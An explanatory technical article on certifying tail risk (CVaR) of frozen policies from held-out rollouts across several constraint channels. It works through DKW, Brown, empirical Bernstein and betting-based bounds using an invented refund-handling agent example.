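# Certifying a policy's risk from held-out rollouts when several constraints must hold

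## What is certified, and from what data?

A risk certificate is a statistical upper bound on the average cost of a trained decision-making system's worst episodes. The tester computes it from a batch of test runs that played no part in building the system. The tester picks a small probability in advance, and the method produces a bound that is too low with at most that probability. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside, which is much of the appeal when the system is a neural network.

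The test applies to a policy, which is a fixed rule that chooses each action based on what has happened so far. Examples include a walking robot's controller and a language model that uses tools to work through a task. The tester freezes the policy first, so that nobody retrains it or edits its instructions between runs. A rollout is one complete run, from a randomly drawn start to the end of the episode. Rollouts of the same policy differ because the starting situation varies, the surroundings respond partly by chance, and many policies also choose actions at random. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) treat a robot simulator as a random number generator, because each run produces a single number, its cost. Their bounds therefore don't depend on the robot's complexity, and a physical test rig can replace the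 simulator.

Most systems can do harm in more than one way. A constraint channel is one separately measured kind of cost with its own limit, and a policy with m channels incurs m costs on every rollout. Separate limits prevent a reduction in one kind of harm from offsetting an increase in another. A single total allows such offsetting, and the navigation tasks in Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) use one that adds up several kinds of violation.

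Every cost below is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest cost possible on its channel. The scaling is harmless, but it requires each cost to have a known maximum. Vincent and colleagues point out that without some prior knowledge of the tail, a tiny chance of an enormous cost could break any bound on the tail average, however many rollouts the tester has. If a cost has no natural maximum, the tester can clip it at a chosen value, and the certificate then applies to the clipped cost.

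### A refund agent with four channels

In an invented example, a shop uses a language-model agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and can pay out money. The shop tracks four kinds of harm, each as a separate channel. These are money wrongly paid, private data disclosed, unauthorised actions and delay. A tester freezes the agent and runs it on n = 2,000 fresh requests. On every channel, the shop limits the average over the worst tenth of episodes (tail fraction α = 0.1) to 0.45. The error probability is δ = 0.05.

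On the money channel, 1,900 rollouts have a cost of 0, 80 have a cost of 0.2 and 20 have a cost of 0.5. If costs are scaled by the largest refund the agent can issue, a cost of 0.2 means the agent wrongly gave away a fifth of that amount.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) measures tail costs in real agents broadly similar to the refund agent. It compares several methods on the same workflows with four underlying language models, scoring the risk of each step and plotting each cost level against the probability of exceeding it. For the refund agent, each channel instead gets one score for the whole episode.

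### Mean, quantile and tail average

The obvious summary of a channel is its mean cost, 0.013 for the money channel. Most methods for training policies under safety constraints put their limit there. To see what can go wrong, suppose the limit on the mean is 0.25 and compare two policies. A steady policy costs 0.1 in every episode. An erratic policy costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and costs 1, the maximum, in the remaining ten. Both have a mean of 0.1 and both pass, although one episode in ten under the erratic policy is as bad as an episode can be. (The erratic policy is Tetteh and Fleming's own illustration, shrunk by a factor of 100.)

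Trained policies can behave this way too. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. On the PointGoal1 task, CPO (constrained policy optimization) had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That figure averages three training runs. Every other combination of algorithm and task exceeded the budget both on the mean and in the tail. This one case is good evidence that the gap can be large, but rather weak evidence of how often a policy with an acceptable mean has one.

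A second summary is the quantile. The (1 − α) quantile of a cost X is the smallest value that X stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α. In finance it is called value at risk, or VaR. According to *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Hong, Hu and Liu, 2014), J. P. Morgan and the RiskMetrics Group promoted it in the mid-1990s, and the Basel II accord on bank capital later adopted it. The quantile marks where the tail begins but does not depend on how large the costs beyond that point are. On the money channel the 0.9 quantile is 0, since 95% of the rollouts cost nothing, and it would still be 0 if all twenty costs of 0.5 rose to 1.

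The blind spot has practical effects. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a GPU batch, and compared each rule with first-come, first-served on the same streams of requests. When the search selected rules for the best mean difference, the worst 5% of differences averaged a 9.2% loss relative to first-come, first-served. That average became a 4.1% gain when the search used the 95th percentile of the difference, and a 6.0% gain when it used the average of the worst 5%. These numbers are rough because there were only five searches per objective, though the 6.0% result varied far less between searches than the other two.

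Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is this average over the tail. Writing q(u) for the u-quantile of X,

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1, the steady policy has a CVaR of 0.1 and the erratic one has a CVaR of 1. CVaR is never below the mean, so a limit on CVaR also limits the mean. A limit on CVaR doesn't limit single episodes. Twenty refund rollouts cost 0.5, more than the limit of 0.45, and the tail average can still be acceptable. Hong and colleagues report that after the 2008 financial crisis the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with CVaR in bank regulation, arguing that CVaR captures tail risk better.

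Some papers index CVaR by the size of the tail, α, as here, and others by the quantile level τ = 1 − α at which the tail starts. Even specialists have mixed the two conventions. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the integral printed in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019), which combined the integration range of one convention with the quantiles of the other.

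The definition averages quantiles because the simpler-sounding "mean of all costs beyond the quantile" can leave out part of the tail. In the money channel, the worst tenth of 2,000 rollouts is 200 rollouts, but only 100 cost anything, so that mean would include only those 100.

| Cost | Rollouts | Number among the worst 200 | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 80 | 16 |
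| 0 | 1,900 | 100 | 0 |

The 200 highest costs sum to 26, so the sample CVaR is 26/200 = 0.13. The quantile is zero, so averaging the costs at or above it would include all 2,000 rollouts and give 0.013, the plain mean. Averaging the costs strictly above it would include only 100 rollouts and give 0.26. The correct calculation adds just enough zero-cost rollouts to those 100 to fill the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this as splitting the atom, where an atom is a single value with positive probability. Policy costs have many atoms, especially at zero, so the distinction matters a good deal.

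### CVaR as a minimum

There is another way to write CVaR, which avoids sorting outcomes into tail and non-tail:

CVaR_α(X) = min over c of { c + E[(X − c)+]/α },

where (X − c)+ is the amount by which X exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced the formula for choosing investment portfolios. They assumed continuous losses, and their 2002 paper removed the assumption.

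Raising c by a small step h increases the first term by h and decreases the second by about h × Pr[X > c]/α, because every outcome above c now exceeds it by h less. The total falls as long as the probability of exceeding c is greater than α, so the minimum is at the (1 − α) quantile. There the expression equals the quantile plus the average excess over it within the worst fraction α, which is the tail average.

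On the money channel, c = 0 gives 0 + 0.013/0.1 = 0.13, c = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 0.008/0.1 = 0.18, and c = −0.01 gives 0.22. The minimum is 0.13, which matches the table. Any fixed c gives a value at least as large as the CVaR, so a poor choice of c can only overstate the risk.

### From an estimate to a certificate

The sample CVaR of 0.13 describes 2,000 past episodes. The shop wants to know the CVaR of the distribution they came from, which the sample only estimates. For these data the sample CVaR is ten times the sample mean, which makes its standard error about 0.014, so a second batch could easily give 0.12 or 0.15. A batch can also miss a rare failure entirely. If one request in 1,000 tricks the agent into the maximum cost, this adds 0.01 to the true CVaR, but 2,000 rollouts will contain no such request with probability about 0.135.

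The estimate also tends to be too low, which understates the risk. The sample version of the minimum formula chooses the c that gives the lowest value on this particular sample, and the average of such minima can't exceed the true minimum. Gribkova, Su and Wang (2026), in *Asymptotic Expansion and Bounds for the Bias of Empirical Tail Value-at-Risk*, derive the size of this bias for costs with a smooth density near the quantile. To leading order it is (1 − α)/(2nf), where f is the density at the quantile, so it halves when n doubles and is larger where data near the quantile are sparse. The result doesn't cover the refund costs, which take only three values. For them the bias is negligible, and the main concern is variation between batches.

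Textbook error bars for the sample CVaR, such as those Hong and colleagues review, become exact only as n grows without limit, and they too assume a density near the quantile. A certificate has to hold at the n the tester actually has. It consists of a number U, which the tester computes from the rollouts, with the property

Pr[ CVaR_α(X) ≤ U ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the held-out rollouts. The true CVaR is unknown, but it is fixed once the policy and the distribution of episodes are fixed. U is random because another batch would give another U. With δ = 0.05, a tester who repeated the whole exercise many times would get a U below the true CVaR in at most 5% of the repetitions, in the long run. The 95% describes the method. It is not the probability that the true risk lies under a particular U, because once the batch is drawn, U either covers the true risk or doesn't.

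The CVaR certificate concerns a property of the whole distribution, which makes it different from a guarantee about the next episode. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives a guarantee of the latter kind. It freezes a policy, runs 19 fresh episodes and derives a level that the score of one further episode will stay under with a stated probability, taken over all 20 episodes.

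Bounds of this type come from distribution-free statistics, which assumes no particular shape for the cost distribution. Thomas and Learned-Miller derived such inequalities for CVaR in general, and Vincent and colleagues applied bounds of this type to robot policies. Karimi and colleagues take the same approach to programs. They use a sample CVaR to guide the search, then compute a 99% upper confidence bound for only the final candidate, using workloads the search never used.

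A gate turns a certificate into a decision by accepting a policy only if the bound on every channel is within that channel's limit. The gate is meant to ensure that accepted policies are feasible, meaning that their true risk is within the limit on every channel under a named distribution of episodes. For the refund agent, this means a true CVaR of at most 0.45 on all four channels. A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts an infeasible policy. For a single channel, Vincent and colleagues show that a policy whose true risk exceeds the limit passes with probability at most δ, provided the rollouts are independent draws. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) describes a gate for m constraints at once, which tests a fixed candidate policy on fresh trajectories and accepts it only if every constraint passes. Those constraints limit the probability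 of a violation instead of CVaR.

The gate limits the chance of accepting an infeasible policy but not the chance of rejecting a feasible one, which can happen simply because n is small and U is loose. For the refund agent, a sample CVaR of 0.13 on the money channel does not determine whether the agent passes, because the gate compares U, not the sample CVaR, with 0.45.

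## How do held-out rollouts give an upper bound on CVaR?

To compute the upper bound that Thomas and Learned-Miller derived in 2019, the tester takes the n observed costs, moves a small share of the probability from the lowest-cost episodes to the largest possible cost, and computes the CVaR of the resulting distribution. This share depends only on n and δ. For the refund agent, it is 0.0274, and the bound for the money channel is 0.404. That is within the shop's limit of 0.45 but about three times the sample CVaR of 0.13.

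### How far off can the observed distribution be?

Let F(x) be the probability that an episode costs at most x. This function, the cumulative distribution, determines the CVaR, and the tester doesn't know it. The rollouts supply an estimate, the empirical cumulative distribution:

F̂(x) = (number of rollouts that cost at most x)/n.

On the money channel F̂ is 0.95 at a cost of 0 and steps up to 0.99 at 0.2 and to 1 at 0.5.

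The dangerous error is for F̂ to lie above F, since high costs are then more common than the rollouts suggest. At one fixed x this error is easy to control. Each rollout either costs at most x or doesn't, so F̂(x) is a proportion of successes in n independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, gives

Pr[ F̂(x) − F(x) > ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²).

CVaR depends on F at many values of x, however, so the tester needs a statement that covers all of them together. The one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality is such a statement:

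Pr[ F̂(x) − F(x) > ε for at least one x ] ≤ exp(−2nε²), if the right-hand side is at most 1/2.

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single cost level, so the bound covers every cost level at once without becoming looser.

The inequality holds whatever the shape of F. We can generate each cost by drawing a number V uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the V-quantile of the cost distribution. The cost is at most x exactly when V is at most F(x), so F̂(x) − F(x) equals the error in the empirical distribution of the uniform draws at the point F(x). The largest error for the costs therefore can't exceed the largest error for the uniform draws, which doesn't depend on F. This remains true when F has atoms, such as the large one at zero refund cost, because they only make F(x) skip some values between 0 and 1.

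Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved their 1956 version with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential, so nobody could compute a bound from it. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured two years later that the constant could be 1. Massart's *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality* (1990) proves the conjecture under the condition stated above and shows that no smaller constant works. Reeve's *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) removes the condition. Le Boudec's *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality* (2026) describes Massart's proof as very long and technical, and gives a simpler proof of the original result. The condition hardly matters for certificates, since it only excludes error probabilities above 0.5.

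A band that limits errors in both directions has a constant of 2, which would raise the refund agent's bound from 0.404 to 0.434. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) use this version in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* because their software reports two-sided intervals. A gate needs only an upper bound on risk, so the one-sided version is enough.

Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives what Vincent and colleagues call the DKW gap:

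ε = sqrt( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ).

With δ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, ln(1/δ) is 2.996. Dividing by 4,000 gives 0.000749, and the square root is 0.0274.

### The worst distribution still allowed

With probability at least 1 − δ, F(x) is at least F̂(x) − ε at every x. The tester also knows that no cost exceeds 1. Many distributions satisfy both conditions, so the certificate has to hold for the one with the highest CVaR.

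A third way of writing CVaR makes that distribution easy to find. For costs between 0 and 1,

CVaR_α(X) = 1 − (1/α) × ∫ (F(x) − (1 − α))+ dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

The formula follows from the definition of CVaR as an average of quantiles. The difference between 1 and the u-quantile is the length of the range of x on which F(x) is at least u. Integrating these lengths over u from 1 − α to 1 gives the area under F and above the level 1 − α, so the CVaR is lower when this area is larger.

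Lowering F anywhere can only shrink the area, so it can only raise the CVaR. Budde and colleagues call this property monotonicity with respect to stochastic dominance. The worst case is therefore the lowest curve that the two conditions permit. For every x below 1, it equals F̂(x) − ε, or zero where that would be negative, and it jumps to 1 at x = 1.

| Cost x | F̂(x) | Lowered curve | Height above 0.9 |
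|---|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9226 | 0.0226 |
| 0.2 up to 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9626 | 0.0626 |
| 0.5 up to 1 | 1 | 0.9726 | 0.0726 |

Multiplying each height by the width of its range and adding the products gives 0.0226 × 0.2 + 0.0626 × 0.3 + 0.0726 × 0.5 = 0.0596. Dividing by α gives 0.596, so the CVaR of the lowered curve is 1 − 0.596 = 0.404.

By the DKW inequality, the true F lies on or above the lowered curve with probability at least 95%, and when it does, the true CVaR is at most 0.404. Vincent and colleagues point out that the limits on all the quantiles must hold at the same time. A separate 95% limit for each quantile would not be enough, because the CVaR averages over many quantiles and a few of their limits could fail in any given batch.

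The CVaR of the lowered curve is the smallest upper bound that follows from F(x) ≥ F̂(x) − ε alone, because the lowered curve is itself a valid cost distribution and could be the true one. A tighter bound requires a stronger statement about F.

### The same bound from sorted costs

Vincent and colleagues write the bound in a form that a tester can compute directly from the sorted costs. Let X(1) ≤ X(2) ≤ … ≤ X(n) be those costs, let b be the largest possible cost, and let k be the smallest index for which k/n is at least 1 − α + ε. Then

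U = (1/α) × [ ε·b + (k/n − ε − (1 − α))·X(k) + (1/n)·(X(k+1) + … + X(n)) ].

Lowering the curve by ε moves probability ε from the lowest-cost episodes to b. The worst fraction α of the altered distribution includes this probability, which contributes ε·b. The remaining α − ε comes from the highest observed costs. A whole number of rollouts rarely makes up exactly α − ε, so the term with X(k) counts the fraction of one further rollout needed to complete the tail.

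On the money channel k is 1,855. The 145 rollouts ranked above it include all 100 that cost anything, and their costs sum to 26. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.013. X(k) is zero, so

U = (0.0274 × 1 + 0 + 0.013)/0.1 = 0.404.

In terms of rollouts, the calculation treats about 55 of the 1,900 harmless episodes as if each had cost the maximum.

### Where the gap comes from

The bound exceeds the sample CVaR by 0.274, which is ε/α. Dividing by α enlarges the allowance because the moved probability is a small share of all episodes but more than a quarter of the worst tenth. The gap is smaller than ε/α when the displaced episodes have nonzero cost. At α = 0.05, the worst twentieth of the money rollouts contains no zeros, and the episodes that drop out of the tail cost 0.2 each. The sample CVaR is then 0.26 and the bound is 0.698. The gap of 0.438 is four fifths of ε/α because each displaced episode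 already cost a fifth of the maximum.

Sampling variation explains only a small part of this gap. The sample CVaR has a standard error of 0.014, which would give a textbook 95% upper limit of about 0.153. The remaining distance to 0.404 seems far larger than the data justify. In the worst distribution, 2.7% of episodes have the maximum cost. If that were the true distribution, the chance that 2,000 rollouts would include no such episode would be less than one in 10^24.

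The DKW inequality can't exclude this distribution because it uses the same allowance, ε, at every height of the curve. The standard deviation of F̂(x) is sqrt(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), which is 0.0112 where F(x) is 0.5 and 0.0022 where F(x) is 0.99. An ε of 0.0274 is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations in the middle of the distribution and about 12 near the top. The allowance has to be large enough for the middle of the curve, but CVaR at α = 0.1 depends on the top tenth, so sharper bounds use a smaller allowance there.

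One practical advantage of a uniform allowance is that a tester can report several quantities without dividing up the error probability, because, as Budde and colleagues stress, every quantity computed from the band is valid on the same event. The refund tester could state that the money channel's CVaR is at most 0.404 at α = 0.1 and at most 0.698 at α = 0.05, and that its mean is at most 0.0274 + 0.013 = 0.040. All three statements are true together with probability at least 95%. The tester could also pick the tail fraction after looking at the costs. This applies only within one channel. Each channel has its own curve, so covering all four jointly requires a smaller δ for each.

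### Why there has to be a largest cost

The term ε·b requires an upper bound, b, that can't be determined from the rollouts. Some such input is unavoidable, though Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem circular to need one upper bound to compute another.

Without a maximum cost, no procedure can turn 2,000 costs into a finite upper bound U on CVaR that is too low at most 5% of the time for every distribution. Suppose one could, and that for the refund agent it returned at most $1,000 with probability 0.99. Suppose the agent is then altered so that one request in 100,000, at random, triggers a payment of $20 million. These payments alone raise the CVaR at α = 0.1 to at least $2,000. A batch of 2,000 rollouts contains none of them with probability 0.98, and it then looks exactly like a batch from the original agent. The procedure therefore returns at most $1,000 for the altered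 agent with probability at least 0.97, so its bound is too low far more than 5% of the time. The same argument applies to a larger batch if the payment is rarer and larger.

*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves the classical result of this kind, which is about means. It considers families of distributions in which every real number is the mean of some member and every mixture of two members is also a member. Within such a family, a test of whether the mean is zero that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time also detects a nonzero mean at most 5% of the time, so it does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random. The proof mixes a tiny probability of a very distant value into a distribution, much as the altered agent does. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates the theorem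 for confidence intervals. If outcomes are unbounded in both directions, no distribution-free method can give a finite-length interval for the mean.

Costs usually can't fall below zero, but that floor doesn't help with an upper bound. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out to show that an upper bound on the mean of a non-negative quantity is impossible. The conclusion carries over to CVaR, because any valid upper bound on CVaR is also an upper bound on the mean.

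The floor makes a lower bound possible. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, a coupon-collecting model with no stated maximum, 1,000 simulations had a mean of 12.90, and the interval for the true mean ran from 11.82 to infinity. Their interval for CVaR was finite, from 7.28 to 9.21. This is consistent with the argument above because their CVaR averages the lowest outcomes instead of the highest, and for low outcomes the floor at zero serves the same purpose as b does here.

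Quantiles can also be bounded without assuming a maximum cost, as Vincent and colleagues do, because a quantile doesn't depend on how large the costs above it are.

Other assumptions can replace a known maximum. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) covers unbounded costs whose tails are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, meaning that the probability of a large cost falls at least as fast as under a normal or an exponential distribution of known scale. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) allows much heavier tails when estimating a mean, but it needs a known limit on the variance or on some other moment, a requirement it traces to Bahadur and Savage. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) groups earlier methods by whether they assume a known maximum, a limit on the variance or a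 condition on the tail.

For a policy under test, the maximum seems the easiest of these to defend. The shop can program its payment system to refuse any refund above a fixed sum, so the maximum holds by construction. It can't enforce a variance or a rate of decay in a comparable way, and the rollouts can't confirm either one outside the range they cover.

### What the maximum does to the bound

Suppose the largest refund the agent can issue is $1,000. The observed losses are then $200 in 80 rollouts and $500 in 20, and the bound of 0.404 corresponds to $404. If the payment system had allowed refunds of up to $10,000 and the rollouts had gone the same way, the bound would have been (0.0274 × 10,000 + 13)/0.1, or about $2,870. The extra $2,466 comes entirely from refunds that the agent could have issued but didn't issue in any rollout.

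Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound depends on the largest possible cost but not the smallest, so its advantage over an earlier bound by Brown (2007) lies with costs that could in principle fall very low but rarely do. Brown's bound requires a continuous cost distribution and limits on the cost from both above and below. The published paper mistakenly said that the new upper bound did not depend on the upper limit and therefore tended to do better than Brown's when that limit was large and rarely reached, which is where it does worst. Thomas corrects this in the errata and thanks Joe Vincent for finding the mistake. The theorem itself was correct, and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), which builds on it to compare the plans of agents that observe their surroundings only partly, states it with the maximum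 included.

Vincent and colleagues note that when an episode's cost is the sum of its step costs, the largest possible step cost times the number of steps is a valid upper bound on the total. This bound can be very loose, because few episodes go as badly as possible at every step. The alternative is to clip the cost, counting anything above a chosen value c as c. For a simulated swimming robot, they clipped so that the total over 20 steps lay between −6.5 and 2 (their costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so most are negative).

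If the shop counts every loss above $500 as $500, none of the 2,000 observed costs changes, and the bound falls from $404 to about $267. But the $267 now limits the CVaR of the clipped loss. The true CVaR can be higher, by at most the average excess over the clip divided by α:

CVaR_α(X) ≤ CVaR_α(min(X, c)) + E[(X − c)+]/α.

With refunds capped at $1,000, the last term may well be negligible. If one request in 10,000 costs the full $1,000, the term is 50 cents. The term could be much larger for the privacy channel. Suppose one request in 10,000 exposes a customer database and leads to a claim of $1 million. That adds about $1,000 to the CVaR, and the probability that 2,000 rollouts contain no such request is 0.82. A clipped certificate excludes nearly all of this harm, so the shop needs another reason to believe the excess is small, such as an access control that keeps the agent away from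 the database.

### How many rollouts are enough?

The best result a test can produce is a cost of zero in every rollout. Even then the lowered curve puts a share ε of the probability on the maximum, so on the 0-to-1 scale the bound is ε/α. If ε is as large as α, the moved probability fills the whole tail and the bound is 1 whatever the rollouts were. Such a bound is vacuous, because the tester knew before running anything that no cost exceeds 1. Avoiding this requires ε < α, and substituting the formula for ε gives

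n > ln(1/δ)/(2α²).

At δ = 0.05 this means 150 rollouts for α = 0.1 and about 15,000 for α = 0.01. These are bare minimums, since even with no failures in 150 rollouts, the bound at α = 0.1 is 0.9993. A more useful figure is ln(1/δ)/(2α²L²), the number of rollouts a channel with no failures needs for its bound to meet its limit L. The last column of the table gives this figure for the shop's limit of 0.45.

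| Tail fraction α | Least n for a bound below 1 | Least n for a bound of 0.45 if every cost is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 740 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 2,959 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 73,969 |

The money channel has some nonzero costs. With the same proportions of costs, it would need about 1,460 rollouts to pass at α = 0.1, so the shop's 2,000 leave some margin. Quadrupling the batch to 8,000 would halve ε and lower the bound to 0.267. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra rollouts than shrinking the tail. Making δ ten times smaller, at 0.005, takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts for the same ε, while making α ten times smaller multiplies the minimum n by 100.

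This steep growth comes from the method and isn't inherent in estimating rare events. Vincent and colleagues' method needs only 299 rollouts to bound the 0.99 quantile at the same confidence. Brown's allowance for CVaR grows with 1/√α instead of 1/α. In the form that Pariente and Indelman give, it falls below 1 at about 2,050 rollouts for α = 0.01, but it doesn't apply to the refund agent, whose costs aren't continuous. At α = 0.1, Brown's allowance takes 205 rollouts to fall below 1, while the DKW bound's allowance takes 150.

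## Can the same rollouts give a tighter bound?

The DKW inequality gave an upper bound of 0.404 on the money channel's CVaR. The same 2,000 rollouts also support a bound of 0.171, with the same error probability and the same largest possible cost. This bound is tighter because it uses the low variance of the costs, which the DKW inequality does not. To get it, the tester has to fix one or two extra numbers before looking at the data.

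### Brown's bound

Brown's 2007 bound adds an allowance to the sample CVaR. For costs between 0 and 1, Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give it as

CVaR_α(X) ≤ sample CVaR + sqrt( 5 ln(3/δ)/(αn) ).

Brown's allowance grows more slowly, as 1/√α, but its constants are large. At δ = 0.05, it is smaller than ε/α only when α is below about 0.07, whatever the number of rollouts. On the money channel it is 0.32, which would make the bound 0.45, worse than 0.404. Thomas and Learned-Miller acknowledge that their upper bound can be looser than Brown's, but they found it significantly tighter in most of their tests.

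Brown's proof requires costs with a continuous distribution, which the refund costs don't have. A tester could make the distribution continuous by adding a tiny random amount to every cost, which would raise the CVaR by no more than the largest amount added.

### Bounding one mean instead of a whole curve

A different route starts from the formula for CVaR as a minimum over c. Any single value of c gives at least the minimum, so

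CVaR_α(X) ≤ c + E[(X − c)+]/α.

The only unknown on the right-hand side is the mean excess over c. If the tester fixes c before seeing the held-out rollouts, the excesses are 2,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1 − c. Any upper confidence bound on their mean then gives a certificate for CVaR.

For the money channel, c = 0 is a natural choice if the tester expects fewer than one request in ten to cost anything. If that expectation is right, the 0.9 quantile is zero and the CVaR is exactly E[X]/α, so fixing c at 0 doesn't overstate the CVaR.

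The simplest bound on a mean is Hoeffding's, which adds ε to the sample average. It gives (0.013 + 0.0274)/0.1 = 0.404, the same as the DKW bound. This isn't a coincidence. For any fixed c, Hoeffding's inequality gives

c + [average excess over c + ε(1 − c)]/α,

and the CVaR of the lowered curve is the minimum of this expression over c. The DKW bound is therefore the best of all the Hoeffding bounds, and the DKW inequality lets the tester choose c after seeing the data, for free. Anything tighter has to come from a better treatment of the mean.

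Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for a cost that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The money channel's standard deviation is about 0.063, so its average varies far less from batch to batch. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, make use of this by estimating the variance from the same data. With sample mean X̄ and sample variance V, their bound is

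E[X] ≤ X̄ + sqrt( 2V ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

On the money channel, V is 0.00393. The three terms are 0.0130, 0.0038 and 0.0043, which sum to 0.0211, and dividing by α gives 0.211. The last term allows for the batch having missed some rare large costs, which would make V too low. This term doesn't shrink when V does, but it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 8,000 rollouts in the same proportions, the bound would be 0.160, compared with 0.267 from the DKW inequality.

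The gain is larger for small tails. When c is at the (1 − α) quantile, at most a fraction α of episodes exceed it, so the variance of the excess is at most α. After division by α, the middle term is at most roughly sqrt(2 ln(2/δ)/(αn)). This grows as 1/√α, like Brown's bound, but with a smaller constant and without requiring continuity. The last term still grows as 1/α, but the factor of 1/n keeps it manageable. At α = 0.01, a channel with no costs needs 1,914 rollouts to meet a limit of 0.45, compared with 73,969 under the DKW bound.

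### Why c must not come from the same data

On the money channel, moving c from 0 to 0.1 loosens the bound to 0.245, and c = 0.2 gives 0.283. The choice of c matters more for a channel such as delay, where every episode has a nonzero value. If all the delay values were between 0.1 and 0.3, c = 0 would give a vacuous bound and c = 0.3 would give 0.33. Rollouts left over from tuning the policy are good for choosing c because they aren't in the held-out batch.

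If the tester tries many values of c on the held-out batch and reports the lowest bound, the 95% guarantee no longer follows. Each value has its own 5% chance of giving too low a bound, and different values can fail on different batches. The lowest bound is wrong whenever any of them is wrong, which can happen more than 5% of the time. The excess over 5% may well be small in practice, because the bounds for neighbouring values of c rise and fall together. To keep the guarantee, the tester can list ten candidates in advance, give each an error probability of 0.005, and use whichever gives the lowest bound. With c = 0 on that list, the money channel's bound would be at most 0.248.

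*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) reduces CVaR to a mean without requiring the tester to supply a c. The reduction uses the fact that CVaR is the largest weighted average of the cost when no outcome's weight exceeds 1/α and the weights average 1. The worst weighting gives each outcome in the tail weight 1/α and every other outcome weight 0. Multiplying each cost by its weight gives a variable Y whose mean equals the CVaR.

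The tester can't compute Y, because the weights depend on the true distribution. But the weights of the 2,000 observed costs average close to 1, so they nearly satisfy the constraint that defines the sample CVaR. With high probability, then, the average of Y over the batch exceeds the sample CVaR by at most a small amount, and the bound only needs an allowance for how far that average can fall below its mean. Since Y never exceeds 1/α, its variance is at most CVaR/α. The allowance's leading term is therefore proportional to sqrt(CVaR/(αn)), which is small when the CVaR is small. With the explicit constants that Mhammedi and colleagues give for costs between 0 and 1, the money channel's bound is 0.266. That is looser than 0.211, but the tester doesn't have to guess where the tail begins.

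### Betting against a high mean

The empirical Bernstein bound is convenient because it has a closed formula, but it isn't the tightest bound on a mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain tighter ones from a game. To find out whether the mean cost could be as high as m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each rollout that its cost will be below m. With a stake of λ, a rollout of cost x multiplies the gambler's money by

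1 + λ(m − x).

If the true mean is m or higher, this factor averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1/20. Reaching 20 units is therefore strong evidence that the mean is below m, and the tester can exclude m at δ = 0.05. The smallest m the tester can exclude is an upper bound on the mean.

Suppose the tester fixes the stake at λ = 0.5 in advance. With m = 0.0171, each episode with zero cost on the money channel multiplies the gambler's money by about 1.009, each cost of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.909, and each cost of 0.5 by 0.759. After all 2,000 rollouts the gambler has about 20 units, so the mean is at most 0.0171, and with c = 0 the CVaR is at most 0.171. The choice of stake matters little here. A stake of 1 gives a CVaR bound of 0.172, and the best stake in hindsight would have given 0.168.

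Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the gambler set each stake using earlier observations. In their simulations, the resulting intervals are much narrower than those from Hoeffding's inequality or empirical Bernstein bounds. They attribute this to the method adapting to the data's asymmetry as well as its variance. They also extend the method to sampling without replacement, which would suit a shop that wanted the average cost over a fixed archive of requests.

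Ville's inequality covers the whole game, so the tester can also update the betting bound after every rollout and stop as soon as it is low enough. The other bounds in this comparison hold only for a batch size chosen in advance. With costs in the same proportions as on the money channel, 200 rollouts are enough for the betting bound to meet the limit of 0.45, while the DKW bound needs about 1,460.

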